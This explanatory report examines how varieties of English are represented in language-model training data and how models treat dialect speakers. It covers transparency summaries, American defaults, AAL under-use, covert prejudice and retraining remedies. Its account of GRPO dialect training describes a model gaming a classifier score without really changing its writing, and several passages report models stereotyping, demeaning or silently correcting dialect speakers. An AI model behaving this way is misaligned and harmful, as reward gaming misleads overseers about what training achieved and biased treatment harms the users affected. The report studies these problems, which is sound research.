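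Developers report human-written answers and human ratings under "other sources", where they have to provide only a general description. The form has no question about the annotators' languages, countries or backgrounds. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they can give the amount of text in very broad ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Even a complete and accurate form would not show how much of the text is in each language variety.

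### What developers have published in Europe

Compliance was slow at first. In late 2025, Open Future's commentary *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing models with brief data descriptions that fell far short of the required form. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 for every published summary. They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

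Of the five documents, Blankvoort and colleagues single out the one for Bielik, a Polish model, for its regional and linguistic detail. Its developers used an optional field to explain that the data covers Polish and EU legal and administrative texts and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional varieties spoken in Poland. But Bielik is a modified version of a Mistral model, and under the Commission's rules a developer who modifies a model has to describe only the additional data. Most readers will therefore still know little about the original model's training data.

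Blankvoort and colleagues graded the summaries on 242 points, such as whether the developers had completed each field clearly. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, scored 93 per cent for transparency, and the Phi-4 document scored 33 per cent. These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, so readers of a high-scoring summary may still be unable to tell whose language the model learned. Bria AI scored 87 per cent, but its data was entirely licensed, and the form requires relatively little information about licensed data.

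More companies published summaries as the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 approached. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted gaps even within one company's range, such as OpenAI publishing a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, but the group still describes much of the information in them as vague or incomplete. The EU's AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

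### California's AB 2013

California took a different approach with Assembly Bill 2013, which became law in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to the public in the state have had to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists sources, types of content and modifications among the required information. It also lists exemptions for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

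The law specifies 12 categories of information, and none is about language variety, region or the demographics of writers and annotators. The closest is a description of the types of data in each dataset. For labelled data, this means the types of label, so developers do not have to say who applied the labels.

According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published documents by the deadline, in varying detail, while xAI sued the state over the law's constitutionality. The firm adds that the law contains no penalties of its own. Another firm, Goodwin (2026), describes OpenAI's document as a short summary that touches on all 12 categories and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the two companies described their data in broad terms and withheld details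 about particular datasets that they considered commercially sensitive.

### Reasons for not recording demographics

Privacy is another reason, besides trade secrets, to leave people out of the documentation, since personal details can identify someone in a small group. The statement for the hate speech tweets, for instance, lists one expert whose native languages were Arabic and Danish, and colleagues could probably work out who that was. The statement reduces this risk by giving separate totals for gender, ethnicity, language and class, so a reader cannot combine them into a profile of one person.

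Bender and Friedman recommend publishing ranges instead of exact values where privacy is a concern, and asking speakers and annotators for permission. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want more demographic reporting for subjective tasks, but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive information when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe. They describe their own 12 coders by gender, countries of origin and fluency in English, but omit their ages.

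Asking for consent leaves gaps in demographic data, because some people will decline. Mintaka's developers invited 516 people to answer questions about themselves, and 116 did not take part. The published percentages describe only those who did, and the others may differ from them.

Documentation also takes time, which some researchers have less of than others. Bender and Friedman imagine a future in which ACL requires a strict form of data statement and rejects papers before review if the statement is missing or insufficient. In this scenario, the rejections reduce the number of papers from under-represented regions, and other researchers stop making datasets because they can reuse old ones and copy the paperwork. Such a rule could reduce the variety of language in the field's data. Bender and Friedman therefore advise against standardising the form before people have experience with it,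 and suggest mentoring for newcomers.

Asking crowdworkers about themselves usually costs little. Nangia and colleagues paid workers at least $15 an hour. At that rate, a one-minute questionnaire for all 362 people who worked on *CrowS-Pairs* would have cost about $90, plus Amazon's fee. Designing the questions and protecting the answers would have added to the cost, but a few questions about language would not have been a serious burden. They would also have been less intrusive than questions about ethnicity or income, though a language such as Kashubian can reveal a person's origins.

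The objection is much stronger for web text, because it is mostly impossible to identify or contact the people who wrote its billions of pages. Bender and Friedman accept that precise demographics may be unavailable. A program that guessed every writer's race or gender would make many mistakes and could expose people who had chosen to remain anonymous. For this reason, Dodge and colleagues measured dialect in C4 and did not try to infer who had written each page.

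Even perfect demographic records wouldn't establish which language variety a text is written in, because people change how they write to suit the situation. For crowd-sourced data, researchers can ask contributors which varieties they speak and which they used for the task, then check a sample of the text. For web data, developers can publish their filtering rules, the share of pages from each country's domains, and counts of American and British spellings without identifying any writers.

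## Which variety do trained models use by default, and who is worse served?

Developers rarely publish how much of each language variety their corpora contain, but anyone with access to a trained model can test which variety it writes. A model's default variety is the one it produces when the prompt neither requests nor signals another. Nayeem and Rafiei traced American and British English from the corpora to the models' answers. For African American Language (AAL) and other varieties, the evidence comes from separate studies, some of which also examine how models treat the people who write in them.

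### How many tokens do British words need?

A model reads and writes tokens, and a program called a tokenizer divides text into them. Developers usually build one by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Words that are common in the sample become single tokens, while rarer words stay in pieces.

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei measured it for nine tokenizers, using their 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. British forms needed more tokens in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was spelling in the Italian model Velvet, where the difference was not significant. The table shows six of the nine tokenizers.

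| Tokenizer | Developer's country | American spelling | British spelling | American vocabulary | British vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | 2.73 | 2.86 | 2.27 | 2.64 |
| StableLM 2 | United Kingdom | 2.73 | 2.86 | 2.27 | 2.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 2.71 | 2.80 | 2.37 | 2.67 |
| Mistral Small | France | 2.81 | 2.89 | 2.45 | 2.79 |
| Velvet | Italy | 2.90 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 2.72 |
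| Falcon3 | United Arab Emirates | 2.44 | 2.56 | 2.03 | 2.41 |

The first two rows are identical because StableLM 2's British developer evidently reused OpenAI's vocabulary. StableLM 2's tokenizer divides every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does, and the 100,256 tokens they share have the same IDs. Llama 3.3 also extends a vocabulary of American origin, so only seven of the nine tokenizers are independent evidence.

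Part of the gap may come from word length rather than the sample. British spellings are often longer (*colour* and *travelling* each have one more letter than their American counterparts), longer words tend to need more tokens, and fertility does not adjust for length. British spelling also adds very few tokens to an ordinary text, because few of the words have a separate British form.

### Which spelling does a model find more probable?

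A more direct test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". Nayeem and Rafiei calculated each version's loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity and is higher for a less probable sentence. They kept only pairs whose versions had the same number of tokens, so that length could not affect the result. They tested five families of small models before and after post-training. The table shows how much higher the loss was for the British version.

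| Model family | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM 2 (1.6 billion) | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral 3 (3 billion) | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 (7 billion) | 0.303 | 0.420 |

All ten models had a higher loss on the British version of every pair. The gap averaged 0.23 per token before post-training and 0.33 after it. Assuming a sentence of eight tokens, a gap of 0.23 makes the American version e^(8 × 0.23), or about 6 times, as probable as the British one, and a gap of 0.33 makes it about 14 times as probable. These ratios are rough because they depend on the assumed length, but both are higher than the three-to-one ratio of American to British forms in the corpora.

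The gap existed before post-training, so post-training cannot be its only source. It is less clear why the gap then grew. Public post-training data is also mostly American, which could have strengthened the preference. But post-training may also have raised the probability of outputs that were already more likely, which would widen the gap even without American spellings in the new data. Nayeem and Rafiei point out that the two versions of each model differ in too many ways for a comparison to identify the cause.

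### American English in models' answers

Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten models 300 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real web searches, and 300 from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They removed questions that contained any form on their list, so the wording offered no obvious clue. Each model answered in about 50 words, first when told to use "English" and then when told to use "British English (en-GB)". They then labelled every answer American or British using DiAlign, their phrase-based score. The table gives the percentage labelled American.

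| Model | Web searches, "English" | Web searches, "British English" | Reddit, "English" | Reddit, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 45.3% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7% | 42.3% | 73.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.0% | 51.0% | 75.3% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 40.5% |
| Mistral Small | 73.7% | 48.0% | 72.3% | 38.7% |
| StableLM 2 | 74.0% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 67.0% |

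By default, every model wrote mostly American English, including those from Britain, France, Italy, China and the United Arab Emirates. Shared web text can explain this pattern, and perhaps training on the output of American chatbots can too. A national preference among developers cannot, because the pattern holds across countries.

The figures for British English are harder to interpret because DiAlign's labels may also depend on topic. DiAlign misclassified only about 10 per cent of BBC passages as American, and an error rate of that size cannot explain GPT-4o's 45.3 per cent. But DiAlign could label an answer about the United States Senate American even if the answer used *colour* and *organise* throughout. Counting British and American spellings in the answers would show more clearly whether the models had followed the instruction.

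All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models follow instructions more reliably, so the 45.3 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to how they respond to a request for British English. The only more recent evidence here is anecdotal. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) reports that the linguist Christian Mair has observed ChatGPT often going back to American English after a request to keep to British. Another linguist, Maria Kuteeva, asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English and got an exaggerated version that drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, a separate variety.

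### Do models answer AAL with AAL?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested whether models continue a text in the variety it began in. It split tweets in two and offered each of six open models an AAL ending and a standard American one. In a held-out set of 2,000 pairs, the models chose the AAL ending after an AAL opening in only 29.5 to 43.8 per cent of cases, but chose the standard ending after a standard opening in 75.5 to 89.1 per cent.

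The preference for standard endings was strongest in sentences with several negatives, such as those beginning "ain't nobody". But the endings differed in authorship as well as dialect, because people wrote the AAL endings on Twitter, while Google's Gemini produced the standard ones by translating them. Machine-written text is usually more predictable than tweets full of abbreviations, so the models may partly have preferred tidier text. Gemma 3's result also depended on the sample, as it chose the AAL ending 63.4 per cent of the time in the main analysis but only 42.9 per cent in the held-out set.

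Conversation is closer to how people use a chatbot. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) took 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAL speakers. They used only interviews conducted by African Americans who knew the speaker well, to reduce the chance that the speaker had switched to a more standard style. They tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running Gemini both with and without a reasoning step before it answered.

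The models first had to detect five grammatical features of AAL, such as habitual *be*. Gemini with reasoning did best, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 means no missed features and no false alarms. Each model then wrote the next turn of the conversation 50 times, using a prompt that summarised the turn's content in one line and did not mention dialect. Despite its high detection score, Gemini with reasoning used the features least. A separate classifier found at least one of them in 14 per cent of the speakers' real turns, 7.5 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's, 7.1 per cent of Gemini's without reasoning and 5.0 per cent of Gemini's with reasoning.

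The human figure comes from only 100 turns, so the true rate could be between about 9 and 22 per cent. Even the low end is above the rates for all three models, but the models may have used AAL nearly as often as the speakers or less than a third as often. The summaries were in standard English, which may also have made the models more likely to use it. The models' AAL was concentrated in a few conversations. Gemini with reasoning produced none in 63 of the 100, while in a handful of others a model used it in nearly all 50 attempts.

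### Underused, overused and misused features

Dunlap and McCoy compared how often particular constructions appear in 272 real interviews and in interviews generated by three models. Each model generated 1,000 interviews in the role of an African American man or woman from a named city. The table gives the number of sentences per 10,000 that contain each construction.

| Feature | Speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
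|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ain't* ("I ain't doing all that") | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |
| Multiple negatives ("I don't never have no problems") | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |
| Habitual *be* ("He be doing too much") | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Completed *done* ("I done lost my wallet") | 11.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

All three models underused every feature in the table except *ain't*, which Gemma used three times as often as the speakers and GPT-4o mini almost never used. The interview prompt mentioned the speaker's race but did not ask for AAL, so the low figures may reflect a default to standard English rather than an inability to produce AAL. When Dunlap and McCoy explicitly asked for tweets in AAL, some features became too frequent. GPT-4o mini used habitual *be* in 87.9 sentences per 10,000, compared with 44.1 in real tweets, and Llama used *ain't* in 880.5, compared with 242.3.

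The counts for grammatical constructions are less reliable than the detectors' reported accuracy suggests, because most of these features are rare. Dunlap and McCoy report that their automatic detectors were at least 96 per cent accurate on a sample of about 500 sentences, but a program that never reported habitual *be* would be right in 99.7 per cent of the speakers' sentences. The detector for omitted forms of "be", as in "Your mama a weight-lifter", was 96 per cent accurate, and a program that never reported the feature would score about the same. The figures for *ain't* are much more reliable because a program only has to find the word.

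Models also use dialect features in a narrower range of contexts than people do. Interviewees used habitual *be* with subjects such as *everybody* and *people*, and none of the models did. For Gemma this may be chance, since its rate implies only about 29 examples in all its interviews. Chance is a less likely explanation for Llama and GPT-4o mini, which produced about 70 and 110 examples.

The invented interviews also contained stereotypes. Dunlap and McCoy read ten from each model and often found absent fathers, poverty, gangs and an "escape" through basketball or the army. They also often found pride in Black history and a more cheerful tone than in the real interviews. They did not analyze the real interviews for themes, so they could not say how often real speakers raise the same subjects.

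More AAL would not necessarily make a chatbot better. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL-speaking evaluators rated chatbots lower as the density of AAL features increased. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses AAL. Someone who asks for tax advice may be happy with an answer in standard English. It is worse for a chatbot to change a user's own writing without being asked, and the same paper cites evidence that Black users find such corrections hurtful.

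### Did annotators teach chatbots to "delve"?

Some words that models overuse have no obvious connection to a dialect. The best known is *delve*. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that, in a search of 26.7 million biomedical abstracts, *delves* rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that had jumped in use without an obvious scientific reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did.

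In a 2024 *Guardian* article that Ugwuanyi quotes, the journalist Alex Hern attributed language models' overuse of *delve* to the African workers who helped train them. He wrote that the word is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that these workers had passed it on to the models. His explanation holds only if post-training caused the overuse, annotators preferred text with such words, and they preferred it because the words are common in their own English. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

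There is good evidence that post-training increased the use of these words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward gave two versions of Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The version without post-training used *nuanced* 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. *Underscore* rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more than the other version did, and 813 of these significantly more than the human authors had. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the most likely cause, but the two versions differ in other training too.

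Juzek and Ward ran two experiments to test whether people prefer abstracts with words that post-training had made more frequent. The first, with 201 people in India, was inconclusive. Participants disliked abstracts that used *delve* in the opening, possibly because they already associated the word with chatbots. For the second, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries where developers often find annotators, 90 per cent of them in Africa. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar content and length, one with many of the more frequent words and one with few. Neither abstract contained *delve* or other notorious words. After exclusions, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4 per cent favoured the abstract with more of the words.

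Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20. Their regression, which allows for differences between people and between texts, gives the same estimate of 0.524. Its test statistic of 33.2 compares that estimate with zero, but an even split would be 0.5. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 0.016, so the plausible range is roughly 49 to 56 per cent, which includes an even split. Juzek and Ward are right that training could magnify a very small preference, but their experiment provides only weak evidence that one exists.

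No study here supports the claim about the annotators' own dialect of English. The second experiment had no American or British group, so it could not show that Africans liked the words more than other people. In their first paper, Juzek and Ward found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any variety in the International Corpus of English, but each national part has only about a million words. Ugwuanyi found that *delve into* occurred about 1.5 times per million words in a much larger corpus of online news before 2023. At that rate, a million-word sample would contain it once or twice, which is too few to compare countries.

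In the news corpus, frequencies were among the highest in Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not at the top. This counts against Hern's claim, but news is not business English, and the later articles may include chatbot text. Hern's explanation therefore remains a guess. Juzek and Ward suggest other explanations, including that hurried annotators treat certain words as a sign of quality, or that young annotators favour words that were already gaining popularity.

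In 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that *delve* in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Ugwuanyi quotes replies from Nigerians who had learned such words at school and feared that teachers abroad would accuse them of cheating.

### Worse answers to dialect speakers

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 messages written by native speakers of ten varieties of English, including standard American and British English. Native speakers rated the replies to the other eight varieties worse than the replies to these two, by 25 per cent for demeaning content, 19 per cent for stereotyping, 15 per cent for condescension and 9 per cent for comprehension. These percentages compare ratings and are not the share of replies with each problem.

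Asking the models to imitate the user's style led to replies that showed poorer comprehension and were especially prone to stereotypes. A user who asks for an answer in Jamaican or Nigerian English could therefore get a worse one.

Later studies extend these findings to newer models and different tasks. Ugwuanyi describes a 2025 test by Fangru Lin and colleagues in which almost all the models, including GPT-4o, did worse on reasoning questions in AAL than in standard English. AAL speakers had rewritten the questions. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, performance fell considerably less when a program inserted AAL features into the questions instead. Tests with artificial dialect may therefore understate the problem.

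In 2026, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* had six models label posts as positive, negative or neutral, once in African American Language (AAL) and once in standard English. A poor translation could change a post's meaning, so the researchers also had the standard version translated back into AAL. They kept only posts for which both AAL versions received the same label and native speakers had judged the back-translation natural. Gemma 3 still labelled 13 per cent of these posts differently in AAL and standard English, and Llama 3.1 did so for 48 per cent.

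Such a model could sort the same customer complaint differently depending on who wrote it. The percentages show that the labels differed, but not whether AAL posts got more negative ones. Llama also often gave different labels to two AAL versions of the same post, so its labels differed partly because it was inconsistent in general.

### Covert prejudice

Models can also associate a writer's dialect with character traits. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise test, in which people hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. Researchers give a language model two versions of a message, such as "I be in my office at 7.30" and "I am usually in my office at 7.30", and prompt it to describe the writer of each. They then compare the probabilities it assigns to words such as *intelligent* or *lazy*. The prompts don't mention race,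 so any prejudice is covert.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the result that the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes of African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. A developer who tested only for insults about named groups would have missed these negative judgements.

Later studies also found bias against dialect speakers, but they did not always find less bias when the prompt named the group explicitly. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of probe and found that all the models it tested associated African Americans with unfavourable traits even when the prompt named the group. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested seven regional dialects, including Bavarian. Every model associated dialect speakers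 with negative adjectives and treated them less favourably in decisions. Calling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing the model a sentence in dialect.

The German result also suggests that models can be biased against a way of speaking even without a racial stereotype. More than 40 per cent of people in Germany speak a regional dialect, so the affected group is large.

The amount of bias measured also depends on the test's format. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of matching tweets either one at a time or together, and showed more bias when they saw both. An employer who asks a model to choose between two applicants is making a side-by-side comparison, so tests that present one text at a time may underestimate the harm.

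*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin in housing decisions, using 260 messages in four varieties. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them. Such versions may exaggerate features that the model associates with Nigerians, so the test partly measures how a model responds to its own imitation of the variety.

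### How far can researchers trace these habits to the data?

The link between corpus shares and model behaviour is strongest for American English. The corpora contain about three American forms for every British one, models assign higher probability to American spellings before any post-training, and models from developers in six countries share the same default. The mixture account of defaults predicts all of this. The evidence is still correlational, because nobody in these studies trained the same model on corpora with different shares of each variety. Nayeem and Rafiei say that establishing the cause would require such an experiment.

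For AAL, scarcity in the corpora is only one possible cause. Gemini is good at detecting AAL features, which shows that it learned a good deal about the variety. A small share of the training data could still explain why a model seldom uses AAL unprompted, but five turns of AAL conversation contain many clues that an ideal model would respond to. Post-training may keep real models from doing so. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a 2025 study by Joel Mire and colleagues of reward models, which score answers during post-training. These models were on average 4 per cent less accurate on AAL texts and often scored standard English higher. Testing GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini as they were before post-training would help separate the causes, but outsiders have no access to those versions.

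A model's prejudice against dialect speakers depends on what its training texts say about them, as well as on how many are in the dialect. A corpus with ten times as much AAL could still teach a model to associate the dialect with poverty and crime if newspapers and films made that association often enough.

Developers may also have chosen a standard register on purpose, so that answers suit as many readers as possible. Nayeem and Rafiei note that ChatGPT and Claude offer "English (US)" as a main language setting. This is a product choice, and it doesn't show whether anyone instructed annotators to prefer American or standard forms. Without seeing the annotators' instructions, outsiders can't tell whether the default register is a deliberate policy or a pattern learned from the training data.

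Even complete access to the training data may not be enough to explain a model's preferences. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) studied why preference training changes which brands a model recommends, and searched 260,000 pairs of answers from the public training data for OLMo 3, an open model. Among requests for advice in the product categories studied, three preferred answers and one rejected answer named the brand that the model later favoured. Four examples could hardly have taught the model this preference directly, so it presumably generalised from indirect associations or from judgements about other things.

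A preference for a word or a dialect could arise in the same way, and counting uses of that word might not reveal it. The annotators' backgrounds might not explain it either, because another language model judged half of OLMo 3's pairs.

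## Can the skew be corrected?

Developers can change the mix of pretraining text, train a finished model further on dialect text, ask for a particular variety in the prompt, or choose annotators for the varieties they speak. Researchers have tried most of these on small open models. So far, the remedies have been more reliable at helping models recognise a variety than at helping them write it well.

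### Reweighting needs a target

If text is labeled by region or variety, a developer can repeat some of it and discard some to reach the intended proportions. In C4, for example, giving American and British English equal shares would mean cutting American text, while matching the two countries' populations would mean adding more of it.

Matching a corpus to world population creates another problem. According to *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (2021), Western Europe supplied 14.6 per cent of a web corpus but has 5.7 per cent of the world's people. Matching population in a corpus of the same size would mean discarding about 60 per cent of the region's text, and languages spoken mainly in Western Europe would lose much of their data.

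The labels are also incomplete. Lucy and colleagues could link 63.2 per cent of English-language websites to a country using the owners' self-descriptions, while country domains such as .uk would have covered only 10.38 per cent. Both methods identify a country, which is a poor guide to dialect.

Suppose that a variety makes up 0.1 per cent of a corpus and the developer wants 5 per cent. If the corpus stays the same size, each text in that variety has to appear 50 times. If the developer keeps all the other text, the number of copies r must satisfy

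0.001r/(0.001r + 0.999) = 0.05,

which gives r ≈ 53. The higher share would make the model more responsive. With two clues of the strength used in the earlier "colour" example, the variety's probability would be 84 per cent instead of 9. Without clues it would be only 5 per cent, so the default would not change.

Repeating dialect documents to correct the skew adds no new sentences. A model that trains on the same page 50 times is more likely to memorise it, and also trains on any caricature in it 50 times. This is a serious problem for African American Language (AAL) because, by the judgements Deas and colleagues collected, only about a fifth of the C4 documents with an AAL score above 0.5 both contained AAL and could plausibly be by a native speaker.

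Labels can also help without any repetition. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news from four continents. In one version of the data, each article began with its web address, country and continent. In the mixture formula, such a tag is a very strong clue to which component a text comes from.

The researchers then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and repeated each question with a different country named. They counted how often the model shifted towards the right answer for both countries. Among models with 3 billion parameters, the one trained without tags did so for 21.36 per cent of the questions and the one with tags for 24.13 per cent. For smaller models, the figures were 6.04 and 7.78 per cent. Training with tags therefore added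 a little to the benefit of naming the country in the question. The test covers local facts, not dialect, and it depends on knowing where the user is.

### Further pretraining on 18 varieties

*DiaLLM* reports the most complete attempt to retrain existing models on dialect. It continued the pretraining of three open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on 19.9 million tokens from 18 varieties in the International Corpus of English (ICE). That is less than a 700,000th of the size of FineWeb, but ICE's compilers planned the collection and recorded where the text came from.

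The researchers then gave the models ordinary instruction training that didn't target any particular variety. Each table cell lists a model's scores at the start, after training on the ICE text, and after instruction training.

| Test | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 70.0 → 55.9 → 53.7 | 46.5 → 45.4 → 45.6 | 48.7 → 41.0 → 40.3 |
| Language tasks rewritten in AAL | 56.1 → 50.3 → 65.6 | 43.2 → 38.8 → 43.8 | 52.8 → 42.3 → 43.7 |
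| Sentiment in British, Indian and Australian English | 86.1 → 89.9 → 90.2 | 87.1 → 87.3 → 84.7 | 85.2 → 82.2 → 82.5 |
| Telling British from American English | 56.4 → 61.3 → 64.9 | 38.9 → 40.6 → 59.3 | 59.4 → 35.1 → 26.4 |

Qwen3 improved on all three dialect tests, Llama's results were mixed, and Gemma got worse on every test. But Qwen3 lost 16 points in general reasoning, which later preference training restored. The researchers did not train a comparison model on 20 million tokens of standard English, so the table does not show how much of the change came from the dialects themselves.

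The researchers tested whether the models would write in a dialect by asking them 25 casual questions, such as what makes a good comfort meal, and counting distinctive words, spellings and constructions in the answers. Markers of Indian English were almost absent from the original models' answers, and remained so after training on the ICE text, which includes Indian English, and after ordinary instruction training.

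The markers became common only when the researchers replaced the ordinary instruction training with training on answers that a program had rewritten in Indian English. Across this training and the preference training that followed, 37.7 per cent of answers contained at least one Indian marker. The share was 10.0 per cent for models trained the same way on Northern British English and 3.3 per cent for those trained on Australian English.

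The researchers call this difference a "robustness-generation gap". Further pretraining and instruction training largely determined how well a model handled dialect in its input, but they changed its own writing only if the example answers were in dialect. The mixture account of defaults predicts much of this. The questions gave almost no sign that the user was Indian, so even a model that had learned Indian English perfectly would have had little basis for using it.

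Human judgements of the rewritten style are hard to interpret. Two annotators per variety compared Llama's answers after dialect training with those of an ordinary chat version. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained answers more dialectal 84 per cent of the time for Indian English, 87 per cent for Northern British English and 48 per cent for Australian English. But the two Indian English annotators reportedly agreed on only 28 per cent of the 25 pairs. At that level of agreement, they could have cast at most 32 votes for the dialect version, yet 84 per cent of their 43 untied votes is 36, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The marker counts are better evidence that the Indian English training had an effect.

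Rewarding dialect directly did not work well. In one method, GRPO, the model produced several answers to each prompt and learned from a score based mainly on a classifier's count of dialect features. GRPO raised that score the most, but in a separate count, dialect markers in Qwen3's answers fell from 2.34 to 0.87 per 1,000 tokens. The model had learned to score well on the classifier without sounding more like a speaker of the dialect.

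### Dialect text made by rule

The rewriting program in *DiaLLM* applies grammatical rules from eWAVE, a database in which linguists record 235 features across 77 varieties of English. Rules can produce a lot of text with little effort, but they do not capture when a speaker would use a feature. After the Indian English training, one of Gemma's answers included advice against judging late people "or are criticizing them". That sentence is ungrammatical even in Indian English, whose speakers use the *-ing* form more widely than Americans do.

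For *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, native speakers, many of them linguists, reviewed eWAVE's features for eight varieties. They marked how common each feature was and whether a chatbot should use it. For some varieties, they thought a chatbot should avoid up to 90 per cent of the features. For example, all of them recognised *like* as a filler word, but none wanted a chatbot to use it.

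Oh and colleagues then had language models rewrite conversations under the revised rules, which also cover vocabulary and spelling. For Irish English, an earlier rule-based method produced a question beginning "Thou have any tips", while the new method changed *linen closet* to *hot press*. Native speakers of six varieties preferred the new text to the older method's output in about 99 per cent of comparisons. When choosing a chatbot's answer, they preferred the version with only the approved features in 80.65 per cent of cases and the version with every feature users might use in 4.23 per cent. The preference for only the approved features was weakest for Indian English, at 53 per cent.

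Training on this text also helped Qwen3-8B recognise the variety of real writing. Its accuracy on ICE texts rose from 38.9 to 58.3 per cent, although the researchers had first removed texts without clear dialect markers. This test measured only recognition. In an experiment with Korean dialects, *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) found that increasing the synthetic examples from 8,600 to 26,600 made models clearly better at identifying a text's region, but their comprehension and writing changed no more than they did between repeated runs.

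### Requests and preference training

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for a particular variety. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, requests for British English made the models' output less American, but not consistently British. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tested the use of AAL by OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. By default, the model used AAL features at 0.9 per cent of the rate in authentic text, even when the user wrote in AAL. When asked to reply in the user's variety, it used them at 56.7 per cent of that rate, so it had evidently learned features that it rarely used by default.

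The quality of the AAL that models write on request depends on the prompt. Fleisig and colleagues found more stereotypes when they asked models to imitate a user's style. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues gave three models two to five authentic examples and had them continue interviews and tweets in AAL (*My LLM might Mimic AAE*, 2025). The 228 Black American annotators, who did not know which continuations were human, generally judged the models' text to be at least as authentic as the human text.

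On a scale from −2 to 2, annotators rated the presence of AAL features at 1.18 in GPT-4o mini's interview continuations and 0.18 in the speakers' own words. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that a score so far above the human one may indicate exaggeration. Llama 3's tweets were a clear exception to the good results, as annotators leaned slightly towards calling them mocking.

Kou and colleagues also tried to use preference training to make a model adapt without being asked. Fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts in two public collections of preference pairs contained recognisable dialect. For a smaller OLMo 2 model, the team added pairs that favoured an answer in AAL or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, over the same answer in standard English.

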